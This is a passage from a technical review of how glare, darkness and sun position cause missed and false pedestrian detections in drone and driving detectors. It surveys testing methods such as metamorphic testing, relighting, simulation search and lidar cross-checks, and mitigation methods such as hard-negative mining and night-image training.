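Vinaykumar and Kamasani imitated glare by adding irregular, soft-edged patches of near-white light, which covered about 18% of the image at the highest strength. The results below are for Faster R-CNN on 862 images from SARD, a collection of drone footage in which actors play injured or lost people. The numbers of people found and missed are calculated from the recall they report.

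| | Original images | Strongest glare |
|---|---|---|
| People found, out of 1,097 | 964 | 690 |
| People missed | 133 | 407 |
| False detections | 33 | 655 |
| Precision | 0.967 | 0.513 |
| False positives per image | 0.04 | 0.76 |

Glare made false detections about twenty times as frequent. The detector also missed more people, but that cannot explain the fall in precision, because precision would still have been 0.95 with only the original 33 false detections.

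Some of the new false detections may have been misplaced boxes on people who were then also counted as missed. But glare caused 622 additional false detections and only 274 additional misses, so unless many people had several misplaced boxes each, more than half of the new false detections must have been somewhere else.

The threshold for Faster R-CNN on these images was already high, at 0.96, so each of the 655 false detections had at least that score. Raising the threshold slightly would not have removed many of them unless many scores were just above 0.96.

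The experiment is limited evidence about cars. The glare was artificial, and the program placed the patches at random, whereas the position of real glare depends on the sun and the water. People seen from a drone often look small and may be lying down, so a bright patch could resemble them more easily than it would resemble a pedestrian in front of a car. The paper gives false-positive counts for only one detector at one strength of glare. Even so, it comes closest of these experiments to measuring how often light causes false detections of people when no one has shaped it to look like a person.

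### Darkness

The same experiment gave a very different result for darkness. Vinaykumar and Kamasani reduced the light by 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the exposure, and added the noise that a camera produces in dim light. The darkest images had about 1/22 of the original light, which they compare to a dim dusk. The table shows recall on SARD at each detector's fixed threshold.

| Loss of light | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
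|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| 1.6 stops | 0.419 | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| 2.9 stops | 0.077 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 4.5 stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three detectors also found nobody in the darkest version of a second collection, HERIDAL, which shows wilderness from a greater height. YOLOv11 still found nobody when it was retrained twice from different random starting points. Some darkened images still contained enough information to detect people. With a loss of 1.6 stops on HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in the same pictures in which RT-DETR found none.

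With a fixed threshold, the detectors might have missed people whose scores had dropped only slightly. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore calculated average precision, which takes all thresholds into account. In the darkest images it was 0.01 or less for every detector, and they conclude that the detections were absent. This is probably right, but average precision would also be close to zero if a detector still drew low-scoring boxes around people but gave many false boxes higher scores.

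The paper gives the false-positive counts for the dark images only in its accompanying data files. But its text describes glare as the only one of the nine effects that added many false alarms, which implies that darkness did not. In the dark, a drone operator would see the same empty screen whether nobody was there or the detector had stopped working.

Photographs taken at night gave a similar recall. YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people in 300 dark drone images of city streets. The detector had learned from pictures of rescue scenes, so the street images differed from its training images in more than darkness, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test it on the same kind of streets by day. After further training on artificially darkened images, it found only 4 of the 759 people.

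Data from a robot on a university campus allow a more direct comparison of false and missed detections in real darkness. *MobileOcc* (Kim, Dumont and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for robots that move among pedestrians. Its labelling process begins with the detector YOLOX and a tracking program, and the researchers checked the output by hand in 300 images. In crowded daytime scenes, the process made 480 correct detections and 5 false ones, and missed 6 clearly visible people, for a recall of 98.8% and a precision of 99.0%. In uncrowded daytime scenes, it missed one visible person and made no false detections.

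At night, recall fell but precision remained high, so missed people outnumbered false detections. This is evidence against a surge of false detections, because if the number of people in view stays the same, steady precision and falling recall mean fewer false detections. For example, a detector with 99% precision that finds 990 of 1,000 people by day and 700 of 1,000 by night makes 10 false detections by day and 7 by night.

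The robot's task was easier than a car's in some respects, because the dataset concentrates on people close to the camera. The tracking program may also have removed brief false detections. The researchers judged the night images by eye, so they could have missed people in the dark, as the detector did.

A comparison of detectors for self-driving cars appears to contradict the campus result. In *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Karbouj, Altenbuchner and Krüger (2026) trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on a mixture of real and computer-generated street scenes, then examined their detections in a few individual images. In a blurred night scene, Faster R-CNN detected people whom YOLOv5 missed, including one in the middle of the road with a score of 0.96. It also produced some false detections in the background, all with low scores. Karbouj and colleagues write that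 Faster R-CNN generated "phantom" pedestrians in low light, and suggest that it had learned to rely too much on stray edges.

One night image cannot show that darkness caused these detections, and another image gives a reason to doubt it. The highest-scoring false detection in the study came from a scene chosen for its sparse traffic, not from the comparison of light and dark. In that scene, Faster R-CNN reported a nonexistent pedestrian with a score of 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, it reported a second with a score of 0.57, so two of its three pedestrian detections there were false.

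Karbouj and colleagues recommend Faster R-CNN for low light, citing an average precision of 32.8% against 30.6% for YOLOv5, but the two detectors had different training sets. When both were trained on the same 5,000 images at the higher resolution, YOLOv5 scored 37.1% and Faster R-CNN 32.8%. Neither comparison separated the test images by lighting, so neither shows which detector works better at night.

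### The height of the sun

In a simulation, researchers can change the sunlight while keeping the street the same. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, did this in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, using the driving simulator CARLA. A virtual car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The researchers combined three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, which made 972 scenarios. They later added 1,056 more with harsher conditions.

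Five detectors scored the sign at each distance. The researchers averaged the scores and treated disagreement among the detectors as evidence of unreliability. A pass required the average to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the distance it needed to stop comfortably on a dry road.

Fog and a low sun did the most harm of all the weather settings. The lowest sun setting in the main set of scenarios was 10 degrees below the horizon, so the effect of "low sun" is largely that of night, not of a camera facing a sunset.

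Two of the published cases show how much light could matter compared with other difficulties. On a clear day, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average score passed 0.75 only when the car was about 13 metres away, which was far too late. On a rainy night, with the same kind of obstruction, the score passed 0.75 about a metre later. The obstruction caused most of the delay. But night and rain made the scores less steady. The average rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 three metres further on, and then recovered.

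In each scenario, Vassilev and colleagues tested whether the detectors found a real sign. They did not count false detections of signs or pedestrians. They cite unnecessary braking as a reason to care about false positives and chose the threshold of 0.75 partly to limit them, but they did not measure whether a lower sun produced more. The detectors were also trained on everyday photographs, so their scores in a simulator may differ from those of a system trained for driving.

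### Darkness or lack of training?

A detector may do badly in dim scenes because the image contains too little information, or because the detector was trained on too few such scenes. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, tried to separate these explanations. They examined 21 properties of images and pedestrians, using six neural networks and two datasets, one computer-generated and one of real streets. They classed a property as a limiting factor only if performance varied with it regardless of how common the property was in the training images.

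Nine properties passed, including distance, fog, a wet road and obstruction, which had the strongest effect. Brightness, contrast, lens flare and time of day did not pass. However, the time-of-day labels covered only ordinary daylight and two lower positions of the sun, not night. Bayzidi and colleagues consider the result provisional and recommend retesting the rejected properties after adding more training images of the rarer conditions.

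One of their nine factors, the strength of the edge between a pedestrian and the background, also depends on light, because a dim street weakens that edge. They introduced it to capture cases such as a dark jacket against a dark building. The brightness of the whole image may matter less than whether the light separates the person from the background.

A detector may fail at dusk because it was trained on too few evening images or because the camera cannot gather enough light. An engineer who knows the cause can tell whether more training images would help. But until someone retrains the detector, the first problem is as dangerous as the second.

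Bayzidi and colleagues also explain why studies of this kind so often leave out false detections. To test whether poorly lit pedestrians are harder to detect, researchers group the labelled pedestrians by brightness and calculate recall for each group. A false detection cannot be assigned to a group, because there is no labelled pedestrian whose brightness could be measured. Properties of the whole image do not have this problem, and for these Bayzidi and colleagues also calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and so does not separate false detections from missed pedestrians.

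*Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) tested seven detectors on ten versions of each of five surveillance videos, four darker than the original and six brighter. Every version contained the same people and background, so any new false detection would have been due to the change in brightness. The design was almost ideal for counting false detections, but the paper scored the detectors by log-average miss rate, which can hide an increase in false detections.

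### Lamps in the dark

It is well established that darkness reduces detections. This happened with three quite different detectors in AegisBench and with real night images on the campus, and Braun and colleagues also measured a much higher log-average miss rate at night. The claim that darkness adds few false detections rests mainly on AegisBench and MobileOcc, neither of which used a camera on a car.

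The projections prove that local light can create a false object. The experiments do not show how often sunlight, shadows or headlights do so on an ordinary road, because the projections were deliberate and the glare that multiplied false detections was artificial.

The two effects also cannot always be separated. A street at night is dark, but it also has headlights, shop windows and reflections on wet asphalt. Darkening a daytime photograph dims the whole picture without turning on any lamps, so the result may underestimate false detections on a real night. Kim and colleagues' campus images included real night scenes, and precision did not fall much, but an average over many images could hide a few in which a lamp or a reflection caused several false detections.

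A small experiment could settle the question for one detector. It would count false pedestrians at one fixed threshold on the same streets with and without oncoming headlights, or with the sun high and low. If the detector's baseline rate were 0.04 false positives per image, as Faster R-CNN's was on the unaltered drone images, about 600 images in each light would usually be enough to reveal a doubling. The images would have to come from separate scenes, because a detector tends to repeat the same mistake in successive images from one video.

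## How are these failures found?

An experiment with headlights on and off requires testers to choose the lights in advance and to know where the real pedestrians are. Both are hard, because nobody has a complete list of the ways light can make a detector fail, and one camera recording 20 images a second produces 72,000 images an hour, far more than people can label. Testers therefore use methods that need few or no labels, or that search automatically for light that causes failures.

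### Changing the light and comparing the output

Metamorphic testing replaces the unknown right answer with a rule about how two answers should relate. For light, the rule is that the detected people should stay the same if nothing in the scene changes except the light. Let $x$ be an image, $L(x)$ the same image in different light, and $D_t(x)$ the set of pedestrian boxes that score at least $t$. The metamorphic relation is then

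$$D_t(L(x)) \simeq D_t(x)$$

where $\simeq$ means that the boxes in the two sets pair off one to one, each pair with an IoU above 0.5.

The relation that a change in brightness should not alter the detected objects applies only while people remain visible. A nearly black image would violate it even if the detector worked properly. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), which studies metamorphic relations written by ChatGPT, includes a more cautious version, in which the change should not "significantly" alter the detected objects.

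Suppose a tester runs a detector with a threshold of 0.5 on a photograph of a street at noon. The detector reports a woman on the pavement with a score of 0.91 and a man at a bus stop with 0.62. The tester relights the photograph as if the sun were 12 degrees above the horizon and runs the detector again. The woman now scores 0.88, the man falls below the threshold at 0.41, and a new box with a score of 0.57 appears beside a parked van. Only the woman has matching boxes in both images, so the relation fails for the man and for the new box.

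The man is plainly visible in the photograph, so the detector has missed him in the new light. The new box is harder to judge. It may contain only the van's shadow, or it may contain a child whom the detector missed in the original noon image and found in the relit one, where light from the side makes the child easier to see. The violation therefore proves that the detector made a mistake at that spot, but not in which light.

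| Detector's output at one spot | If nobody is there | If a person is there |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the new light only | New spurious detection | Old missed detection, now corrected |
| Box in the original light only | Old spurious detection, now gone | New missed detection |
| Box in both | Spurious detection in both; no violation | Correct in both |
| Box in neither | Correct in both | Missed detection in both; no violation |

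Someone has to look at the spot, or consult a label or another sensor, to find out which answer is wrong. This still saves a lot of work, because only the boxes without a partner need checking. But the test can never find the failures in the lower half of the table, so a detector that reports a poster as a pedestrian in every light passes.

Some violations occur because a detector can gain or lose boxes with confidence scores near the threshold, even in steady light. A tester can measure how often this happens by comparing successive photographs taken in the same light. Only a violation rate above this background rate is evidence that changes of light affect the detector.

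### MetaOD and TigAug

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) introduced MetaOD, the first metamorphic test built for object detectors. MetaOD cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another without overlapping the objects already there; it does not change the light. The detector should then report the same objects as before, plus the new one. Wang tested four commercial services (from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft) and four freely available detectors on 292,206 such images, and the results for 38,345 of them (13%) did not match this expectation. The test cost about $540 in computing fees.

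Pasting the object close to an existing one worked best, producing 2,529 violations in a trial on 14,850 images, against 1,454 when the program chose the place at random. Wang inspected about 800 of the violations by hand and classed them all as recognition failures. That category includes overlooked objects and reports of objects that don't exist, so it is unclear how many of the 38,345 total violations were false detections. The published examples show overlooked objects, such as a cyclist who was no longer detected when a car was added nearby.

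MetaOD is also poorly suited to finding false pedestrians because it compares outputs by average precision instead of comparing the boxes directly. It treats the detector's output on the original photograph as the truth and requires an average precision of 100% on the altered one. A real person whom the detector finds only in the altered image therefore counts as an error. Average precision falls only if a false box scores higher than some correct box of the same category, so a new false pedestrian with the lowest score in the image leaves it at 100%. If the original output contained no pedestrians, the usual calculation skips that category, and any false pedestrian in the altered image would be missed.

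*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to traffic lights and did change the illumination. Its program makes twelve kinds of edit, including lens flare, overexposure and underexposure. The researchers ran four detectors on edited images from two collections of street scenes. People had already labelled the traffic lights in these images, so the researchers could check the detectors' answers against the labels. The detectors' mean average precision was 39.8% lower on the edited images.

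That figure again combines missed and spurious detections, but in one clear example of a spurious detection, a detector reported a car's tail light as a traffic light after a weather or camera edit. One would expect this error with an object that was already ambiguous before the edit.

Such results depend heavily on the strength of the edit. On one of the collections, underexposure caused the smallest loss of all for three of the four detectors. But Lu and colleagues had set underexposure to level 1 on their software's severity scale and overexposure to level 4, so the result does not mean that too little light harms detection less than too much.

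Lu and colleagues also measured how often their edits looked wrong. Students spent about two months checking the images and judged an average of 27.9% unnatural. The share was under 10% for the two exposure edits, but between 32% and 56% for lens flare and several others. The detectors' losses shrank when the unnatural images were removed, so the editing itself caused some of the original failures, rather than the conditions it was meant to imitate.

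### Comparing two detectors

A tester can also run two detectors on the same unedited image, which is called differential testing. Any pedestrian that only one of them reports is suspect. The method needs no labels, but it produces many false leads. Wang avoided it because detectors differ so much in how many objects they recognise. On the same 500 photographs, the eight systems' totals ranged from 1,290 to 7,349 objects, probably mostly because the systems can handle different sizes and categories of object.

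Two detectors can also make the same mistake. If both were trained on daytime images with few long shadows, both may report the same shadow as a person, and comparing them will miss the error. Differential testing is more useful for lighting when testers compare how each detector's output changes under a new light. If the new light makes only one detector report an extra pedestrian, that disagreement can help testers decide which of the many metamorphic violations a person should review first.

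### The light or the edit?

A metamorphic test is reliable only if the edit changes nothing except the light. If the editing program also alters the shape of a bollard, a new pedestrian detection beside it may result from the altered shape rather than the light.

Brightness and contrast edits carry the least risk because they apply the same formula to every pixel, so they can't draw a new outline. For the same reason, they can't move a shadow, so they leave out the kind of light that seems most likely to create a false pedestrian. They also can't recover detail that the camera has already clipped. Darkening a white patch of sky turns it grey, whereas a shorter exposure would have revealed the clouds.

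Moving the sun in a photograph is much harder, because the program must remove the old shadows and work out where the new ones fall. In Shadow Transfer, Carlson and colleagues gave a neural network the distance of each point in the scene, the category of each object and the sun's new position. The network uses these to predict the brightness of every pixel, and a second network adds the colour. The first network has to redraw textures, such as those of a coat or a wall, because it does not take the brightness from the photograph.

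A real scene can't be photographed at the same moment under a different sun, so the researchers tested the method in a simulator, where they could drive the same routes under nine sun positions. The similarity between the predicted and true images averaged between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the sun position, on a scale where 1 means identical. The method did better than rival methods in nearly every case, but its images still differed from the true ones in ways that a detector might react to.

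*SIMBAR* (Zhang, Tseng and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds the scene as a three-dimensional surface before relighting it. The program estimates depth from a single photograph, fits a grid of 129 by 129 points to the scene, and traces rays from the sun's original and new positions to find both sets of shadows. Neural networks then clean up the shadows and produce the final image. In a photograph 1,240 pixels wide, a pedestrian 30 pixels wide spans only about three grid points, so the pedestrian's new shadow can have only a rough outline.

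An older method that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison mistakenly constructed surfaces in the empty sky, which cast "phantom shadows" on the street. The team removed these shadows by cutting the sky out of the input images, but their own program still left traces of strong shadows from the original images. A detector that reports a pedestrian in a phantom shadow has made a real error, but no camera would record such an image.

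Relit images can still be useful in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on street scenes recorded around noon and tested it on simulated morning and sunset versions, where it detected 283 cars that did not exist. Including relit images in the training reduced these false detections to 95 and missed cars from 302 to 157. But images relit with the older method also reduced false detections, to 133, so an improvement after training is weak evidence that an individual relit image is accurate enough to serve as a test.

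### Rebuilt streets and simulators

Measurements from several sensors give a better basis for relighting than one photograph. *Neural Lighting Simulation for Urban Scenes* (Pun, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents LightSim, which reconstructs a street from the cameras and lidar of a passing car. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. The program separates moving objects from the background, estimates the light from the sun and sky, and can then render the street with the sun in a different position. Because the shadows come from one three-dimensional model, they stay consistent from image to image, which matters for detectors and trackers that use video.

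Pun and colleagues had no matching real image for each generated one, so they measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Lower values are better. LightSim scored 87.1, while a simple program that only shifted the colours and cast no new shadows scored 85.4. Images can therefore score well for realism even when they leave out the change that a tester wants to study.

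LightSim has two weaknesses that are directly relevant to false pedestrians. It cannot cleanly remove sharp shadows from scenes recorded in bright sun, so the relit street may have shadows from two different sun positions. It also cannot model street lamps, traffic lights or headlights, so its night scenes lack much of what distinguishes a real night from a darkened day. *InvRGB+L* (2025) describes a reconstruction method, also based on cameras and lidar, that can add controllable lights to a night scene. The paper uses the method's night images to train a car detector.

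A simulator can change the light in a scene without any image editing. *ReLumix* (2025) recorded 75-second drives in the CARLA simulator and replayed each under ten kinds of light and weather, with every vehicle in the same place. The 75 scenes yielded over 1.12 million images. The dataset was made to train a relighting program, but its design also suits metamorphic tests of detectors. The simulator stores the position of every object, so testers can check immediately whether a new box contains a person. But detectors may not make the same mistakes on virtual streets as on real ones.

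### Diffusion models

The newest editing programs are diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise and can follow a written instruction such as "make it sunset". They are easy to use and often produce convincing pictures, but they are also the most likely to change something besides the light, because they fill in whatever is plausible.

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used three such methods to test lane-keeping systems in seasons, places and times of day that the simulator lacked. Depending on the method, between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, meaning that the road had kept its shape. The tests revealed 600 failures, twenty times as many as the simulator's own conditions did. However, the method that found the most failures also produced the images that people rated least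 realistic, and Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of realism may have misled the systems.

They filtered the images with a program that compares the outline of the road before and after editing. On 87 pairs of images where human judges agreed, it wrongly rejected 16 pairs and wrongly accepted 3, so about 6% of the 51 images it accepted were errors. The filter would not help with pedestrians, because it checks only the road. The editing method with the highest share of valid images would not help either, because it copies the road unchanged and repaints the surroundings. A noon road ends up under an evening sky, no new shadow can fall on the asphalt, and people on the pavement may disappear.

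Later programs still make unintended changes to the scene. *AutoMT* (2025), a system that uses language models to devise driving tests, also removed some trees when instructed to add pedestrians. The researchers considered the trees irrelevant to the test, but trees would matter a great deal in a test of light, since detectors sometimes mistake them and their shadows for people. Human raters scored 64.5% of AutoMT's 118 edited test cases better than neutral for consistency with the original, but agreement among the raters was only fair. *WarpI2I* (2026) reports that two earlier relighting models often failed to preserve the contents of driving scenes. Human raters judged that its own model did better.

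The most direct measurement of how much relighting an image can harm detection comes from a program built to help detectors work in the dark. In *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to replace the light in an image with even, neutral light. This helped a detector considerably in fog. In simulated sunset scenes, which the detector already handled well, it lowered the F1 score from 0.927 to 0.864, a drop Xu and colleagues attribute to artefacts of the model. False and missed detections together rose from about 16 to 31 for every 100 correct detections. A tester who used such a model to vary the light might have wrongly blamed the sunset for about half of those 31 errors. Xu and colleagues also found invented details in the model's images, such as altered lettering and unnatural textures.

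Human ratings catch only some editing errors, because people notice a missing tree more readily than a slight change in the edge of a post. Comparing each result with a known correct version is stricter. *Relit-LiVE* (2026), a method for relighting video, was scored this way on computer-generated scenes and on real photographs taken under several lights. A tester can also ask an editing program to relight an image with the light it already has. Pun and colleagues trained their network to return the original image in this case. The same condition can serve as a check before a test, because any new pedestrian in the result must come from the program and not from a change of light.

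### Searching for the worst light

All the tests so far use lights that someone selected. In search-based testing, an optimisation program selects them, guided by the results of earlier trials. The tester must supply a simulator, the variables that the program may alter, and a number for it to maximise. For spurious detections, a suitable number is the highest confidence score of any pedestrian box that matches no simulated person:

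$$f(\theta) = \max_{b\,\in\,G(\theta)} s(b)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the light settings, $G(\theta)$ for the boxes with nobody in them, and $s(b)$ for the score of box $b$. The search uses the score because a count of false detections would be zero at almost every setting and could not guide the search. The score still separates those settings, since 0.38 is closer to a failure than 0.06.

Suppose the program examines a virtual street without people. It renders the street under several random settings, keeps those with the highest false scores, changes them slightly and repeats. The best result of each round might develop like this:

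| Round | Height of sun | Angle between sun and direction of travel | Exposure | Highest false score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 90° | Normal | 0.06 |
| 5 | 20° | 60° | Normal | 0.19 |
| 10 | 14° | 20° | Normal | 0.38 |
| 15 | 11° | 15° | Half | 0.61 |

The program found a false pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5. It needed 300 images, with 20 trials per round. Trying every combination of 30 heights, 36 directions and 10 exposures would have taken 10,800 images, and each further variable would multiply that number.

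Published searches have had other goals. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) applied the approach to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated an earlier search in two simulators. The system under test was required to detect pedestrians at risk of a collision, which a system that reported pedestrians everywhere would also do. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) discusses an earlier search for cases in which a car with automatic braking detects a pedestrian but still hits them. It also reports a replication, on a different driving function, that varied the speeds of the car and the pedestrian and the moment the pedestrian starts to run, but not the light.

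The technique could also be used to search for false pedestrian detections. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) tested a camera detector in a simulated drive with 13 discrete variables and 3 continuous ones. It began with a covering array, a small set of trials that includes every combination of values for any few variables, and then used optimisation to search for the most dangerous cases. Sun height and exposure could replace some of these variables.

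An optimiser will exploit any flaw that raises the score, including flaws in the simulator. If a detector happens to give a high score to the jagged shadow of a virtual tree, the search will find that tree. Two safeguards are to repeat the result in another simulator and to vary the settings around the failure. The sun moves across the sky by 15 degrees an hour, so a false pedestrian that persists over 2 degrees of the sun's path would last about eight minutes on a real street. One that vanishes after a hundredth of a degree would last about two seconds and is more likely to be a quirk of the rendering. Even a solid result shows only that some lighting can cause the failure, not how often cars encounter that lighting.

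### Errors in recorded drives

Recordings of real drives include lighting that nobody thought to simulate, but the detector's errors are hard to pick out without labels. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this by comparing images that should agree. If a detector finds a car in one image, a tracking program can predict where the car should be in the next. If the detector finds nothing there, it may have missed the car. The same comparison works between the left and right images of a stereo camera.

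Many of these disagreements are harmless, for example when the tracker has drifted off the car. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise the real errors from features such as the predicted box's position, size, score and overlap with other boxes. For Faster R-CNN on real street scenes, treating every disagreement between successive images as an error gave an average precision of 0.71, and the classifier raised this to 0.92.

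The method finds only missed objects and was tested only on cars. It leaves out false detections partly because test drivers notice these more easily, when the car stops or swerves for no reason. One could reverse the comparison and flag a pedestrian who appears in a single image and then vanishes. That would catch a momentary false detection, but not one caused by a shadow that stays on the road for two seconds, because the detector can make the same mistake in forty successive images and in both images of a stereo pair.

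Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024), in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, used optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the image moves between one image and the next. Their measure, c-flow, takes the median sideways movement inside a pedestrian's box over several images and fits a straight line to it. The score is

$$\text{c-flow} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\Delta d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

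where $\Delta d$ is the latest change in the length of the box's diagonal, $\varepsilon$ is the deviation of the movement from the line, and both are first normalised. The sigmoid function converts the ratio into a number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 indicates an abrupt change in movement, which often accompanied a missed detection. If the detector reports no box in the latest image, the program extrapolates one from the earlier images.

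Lyssenko and colleagues tested c-flow on 142 recorded encounters with pedestrians. Among pedestrians less than two seconds from a possible collision, c-flow with a threshold of 0.3 flagged at least 94% of the missed detections and at most 2% of the correct ones. Correct detections with low c-flow values usually involved a distant or partly hidden person, or a badly placed box.

They mention ghost objects as a danger but did not test whether c-flow identifies them. C-flow probably would identify a false pedestrian that jumps about, such as one caused by a flickering lamp. It is less likely to identify a shadow on the road. As the car approaches, the shadow moves through the image as smoothly as a person standing at the same spot, so its c-flow could well be high.

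### Disagreement with lidar, and braking for nothing

A second sensor can expose a persistent camera mistake if light affects the two sensors differently. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance, so a shadow has no height in its data. When the camera's detector reports a pedestrian 15 metres ahead and the lidar has measured only flat road there, the detection is very likely false. Ramanagopal and colleagues recommend using other sensors to find false detections.

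Such comparisons can save labour. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes a program called Fixy, which links lidar observations with human labels over time and ranks the places where they are least consistent. People had searched 46 scenes by hand in a collection of drives published by Lyft and found labelling errors in 32. Fixy's ten highest-ranked results included at least one real error in each of those 32 scenes. These errors were also omissions, but by the human labellers. To find false pedestrian detections, a tester would instead rank camera detections by how little lidar evidence supports them.

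The comparison with lidar is weaker at long range, where few laser pulses strike a person, so a lack of returns proves little. It also fails for statues, because they are solid. A poster on a wall gives the lidar a surface at the right distance, although the surface is flat. Many cars with automatic braking have no lidar, so a manufacturer would have to fit one to its test vehicles to make the comparison.

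The simplest method is to review every recording in which the car braked with no obstacle present. This focuses the review on errors that affected the car's driving. But it misses false detections that later checks in the car's software rejected, and a change to that software could let those through. Something else may also have caused the braking, such as a radar echo or a map error, so the reviewer needs the detector's output from just before the car braked.

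### Which method for which purpose

| Method | Main cost | Realism | Chance of revealing an unlisted condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness edits | Inspecting the violations | Good for exposure; no new shadows | Very low |
| Relit photographs | Checking for editing artefacts | Plausible, with errors in shadows and detail | Low |
| Reconstructed streets | Recording with lidar; rebuilding each scene | Good by day, limited at night | Low |
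| Simulation with search | Building the streets; many trials | Depends on the simulator | Moderate, for new combinations of known variables |
| Recorded drives | Collecting drives; checking suspects | Real | High |
| Review of braking | Many hours of driving | Real | High, but only for errors that cause braking |

Searching through simulated conditions can show, for example, that a low sun causes false detections only when the road is wet and the exposure is short. But if sunlight through the railings of a particular bridge resembles a row of legs, a search will miss it unless someone has added such a bridge to the simulator. Only recordings from real roads can reveal cases that nobody has modelled. However, they cannot establish that the light caused the false detection, because the traffic, the weather and the people change along with the light.

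The methods therefore work best together. Suppose a comparison with lidar flags a false pedestrian near the bridge at 6:40 in the evening. An engineer can calculate the sun's direction from the time and the car's position, rebuild the street in simulation, and move the sun to see whether the false pedestrian appears and disappears with the shadow of the railings. If it does, a search can map the hours and camera exposures at which it appears. The engineer can then check whether the failure is an artefact of the simulation by driving past the bridge at 6:40 the next evening, when the sun will be within about half a degree of where it was.

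## How can spurious detections be suppressed, and at what cost in missed people?

An engineer who has traced a false pedestrian to the shadow of some railings could remove it by raising the detection threshold, but the detector would then also miss every real person who scores below the new threshold. A low threshold lets through more false detections. At the workable thresholds that Feifel and colleagues chose, even the best detector reported nearly one false pedestrian for every two images.

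Engineers look for additional information to distinguish real people from false detections, such as previous images or readings from a second sensor. Most filters that use this information can still remove a real person. They differ in how many people they remove and in which people they are most likely to remove, such as those who are half hidden, badly lit or newly in view.

### Training with things that are not people

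Poles and tree trunks often score highly as pedestrians because of their strong vertical edges. To lower these scores, Kozlov and Osokin (2018), in *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU*, collected street images without people, ran their trained detector on them, and kept those in which it detected something with a score above 0.3. Engineers call such examples hard negatives. They are easy to collect because every pedestrian detection in them is false, so nobody has to draw labels.

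In the first attempt, further training with these images reduced false detections but made the detector less accurate overall. Kozlov and Osokin suspected that the network was getting worse at detecting people as it learned to reject poles. They halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, and repeated the training. At 0.1 false positives per image, the miss rate then fell from 24% to 14%.

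Average precision stayed the same, and Kozlov and Osokin acknowledge that the strongest false detections remained, though with lower confidence. The miss rate fell because the poles' lower scores allowed a lower threshold at the same number of false positives per image (FPPI), so the detector found more real people. A car that kept its old threshold would instead report fewer poles as people, but it could miss more real people if their scores had dropped too.

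An engineer could treat evening shadows in the same way, although Kozlov and Osokin did not test this. Someone would have to make sure that the images contained no people, because overlooking a person in the shade would train the network to ignore people in that light.

*A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* addresses a different fault in training. A candidate box that overlaps a labelled person too little normally counts as background, even if it contains most of a torso. The method runs a small classifier over the background boxes and drops those that look like people, so the network no longer learns to reject parts of people. But the classifier may also drop a pole or shadow that looks like a person, which is the kind of example that Kozlov and Osokin added.

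Two more filters work while the detector is running. In one, the same classifier rejects candidate boxes before the detector's second stage. The other splits each box down the middle and keeps it only if the left and right halves both score as a person. Each half of a person has a shoulder and a leg, whereas a pole with a shadow beside it may look like a person in only one half. This test could also reject a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van.

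The method modestly lowered the log-average miss rate of a small detector, by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points across three public collections of street scenes. With all its parts switched on, it added 164 milliseconds per image to the 377 milliseconds the detector already needed on a cheap embedded computer. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres in the added time.

### Training for the night

Training on night images mainly raises the confidence scores that a detector gives to people in the dark. This helps suppress false detections indirectly, because an engineer can then raise the detection threshold without missing as many people.

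Labelled night images are scarce, so George, Khalid and colleagues generated their own in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026). They used a diffusion model to turn 4,266 daytime images from EuroCity Persons into night scenes, and reused the daytime labels. Those labels are correct only if every person stays in the same place in the image, so while training the model they ran a separate detector on its images and penalised the model when the detector's output no longer matched the labels.

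They then retrained two daytime detectors, one from the Pedestron collection of pedestrian detectors and one from the YOLO family. The table shows log-average miss rates on real night images.

| Additional training | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| Night images from InstructPix2Pix | 37% | 29% |
| Night images from CycleGAN-Turbo | 21% | 21% |
| Night images from the new model | 16% | 18% |
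| The same, plus some real night images | 14% | 17% |
| 4,000 real night images | 14% | 16% |

The fifth row includes roughly 850 added real images for Pedestron and 210 for YOLO. With these images, Pedestron did as well as with the full set of 4,000.

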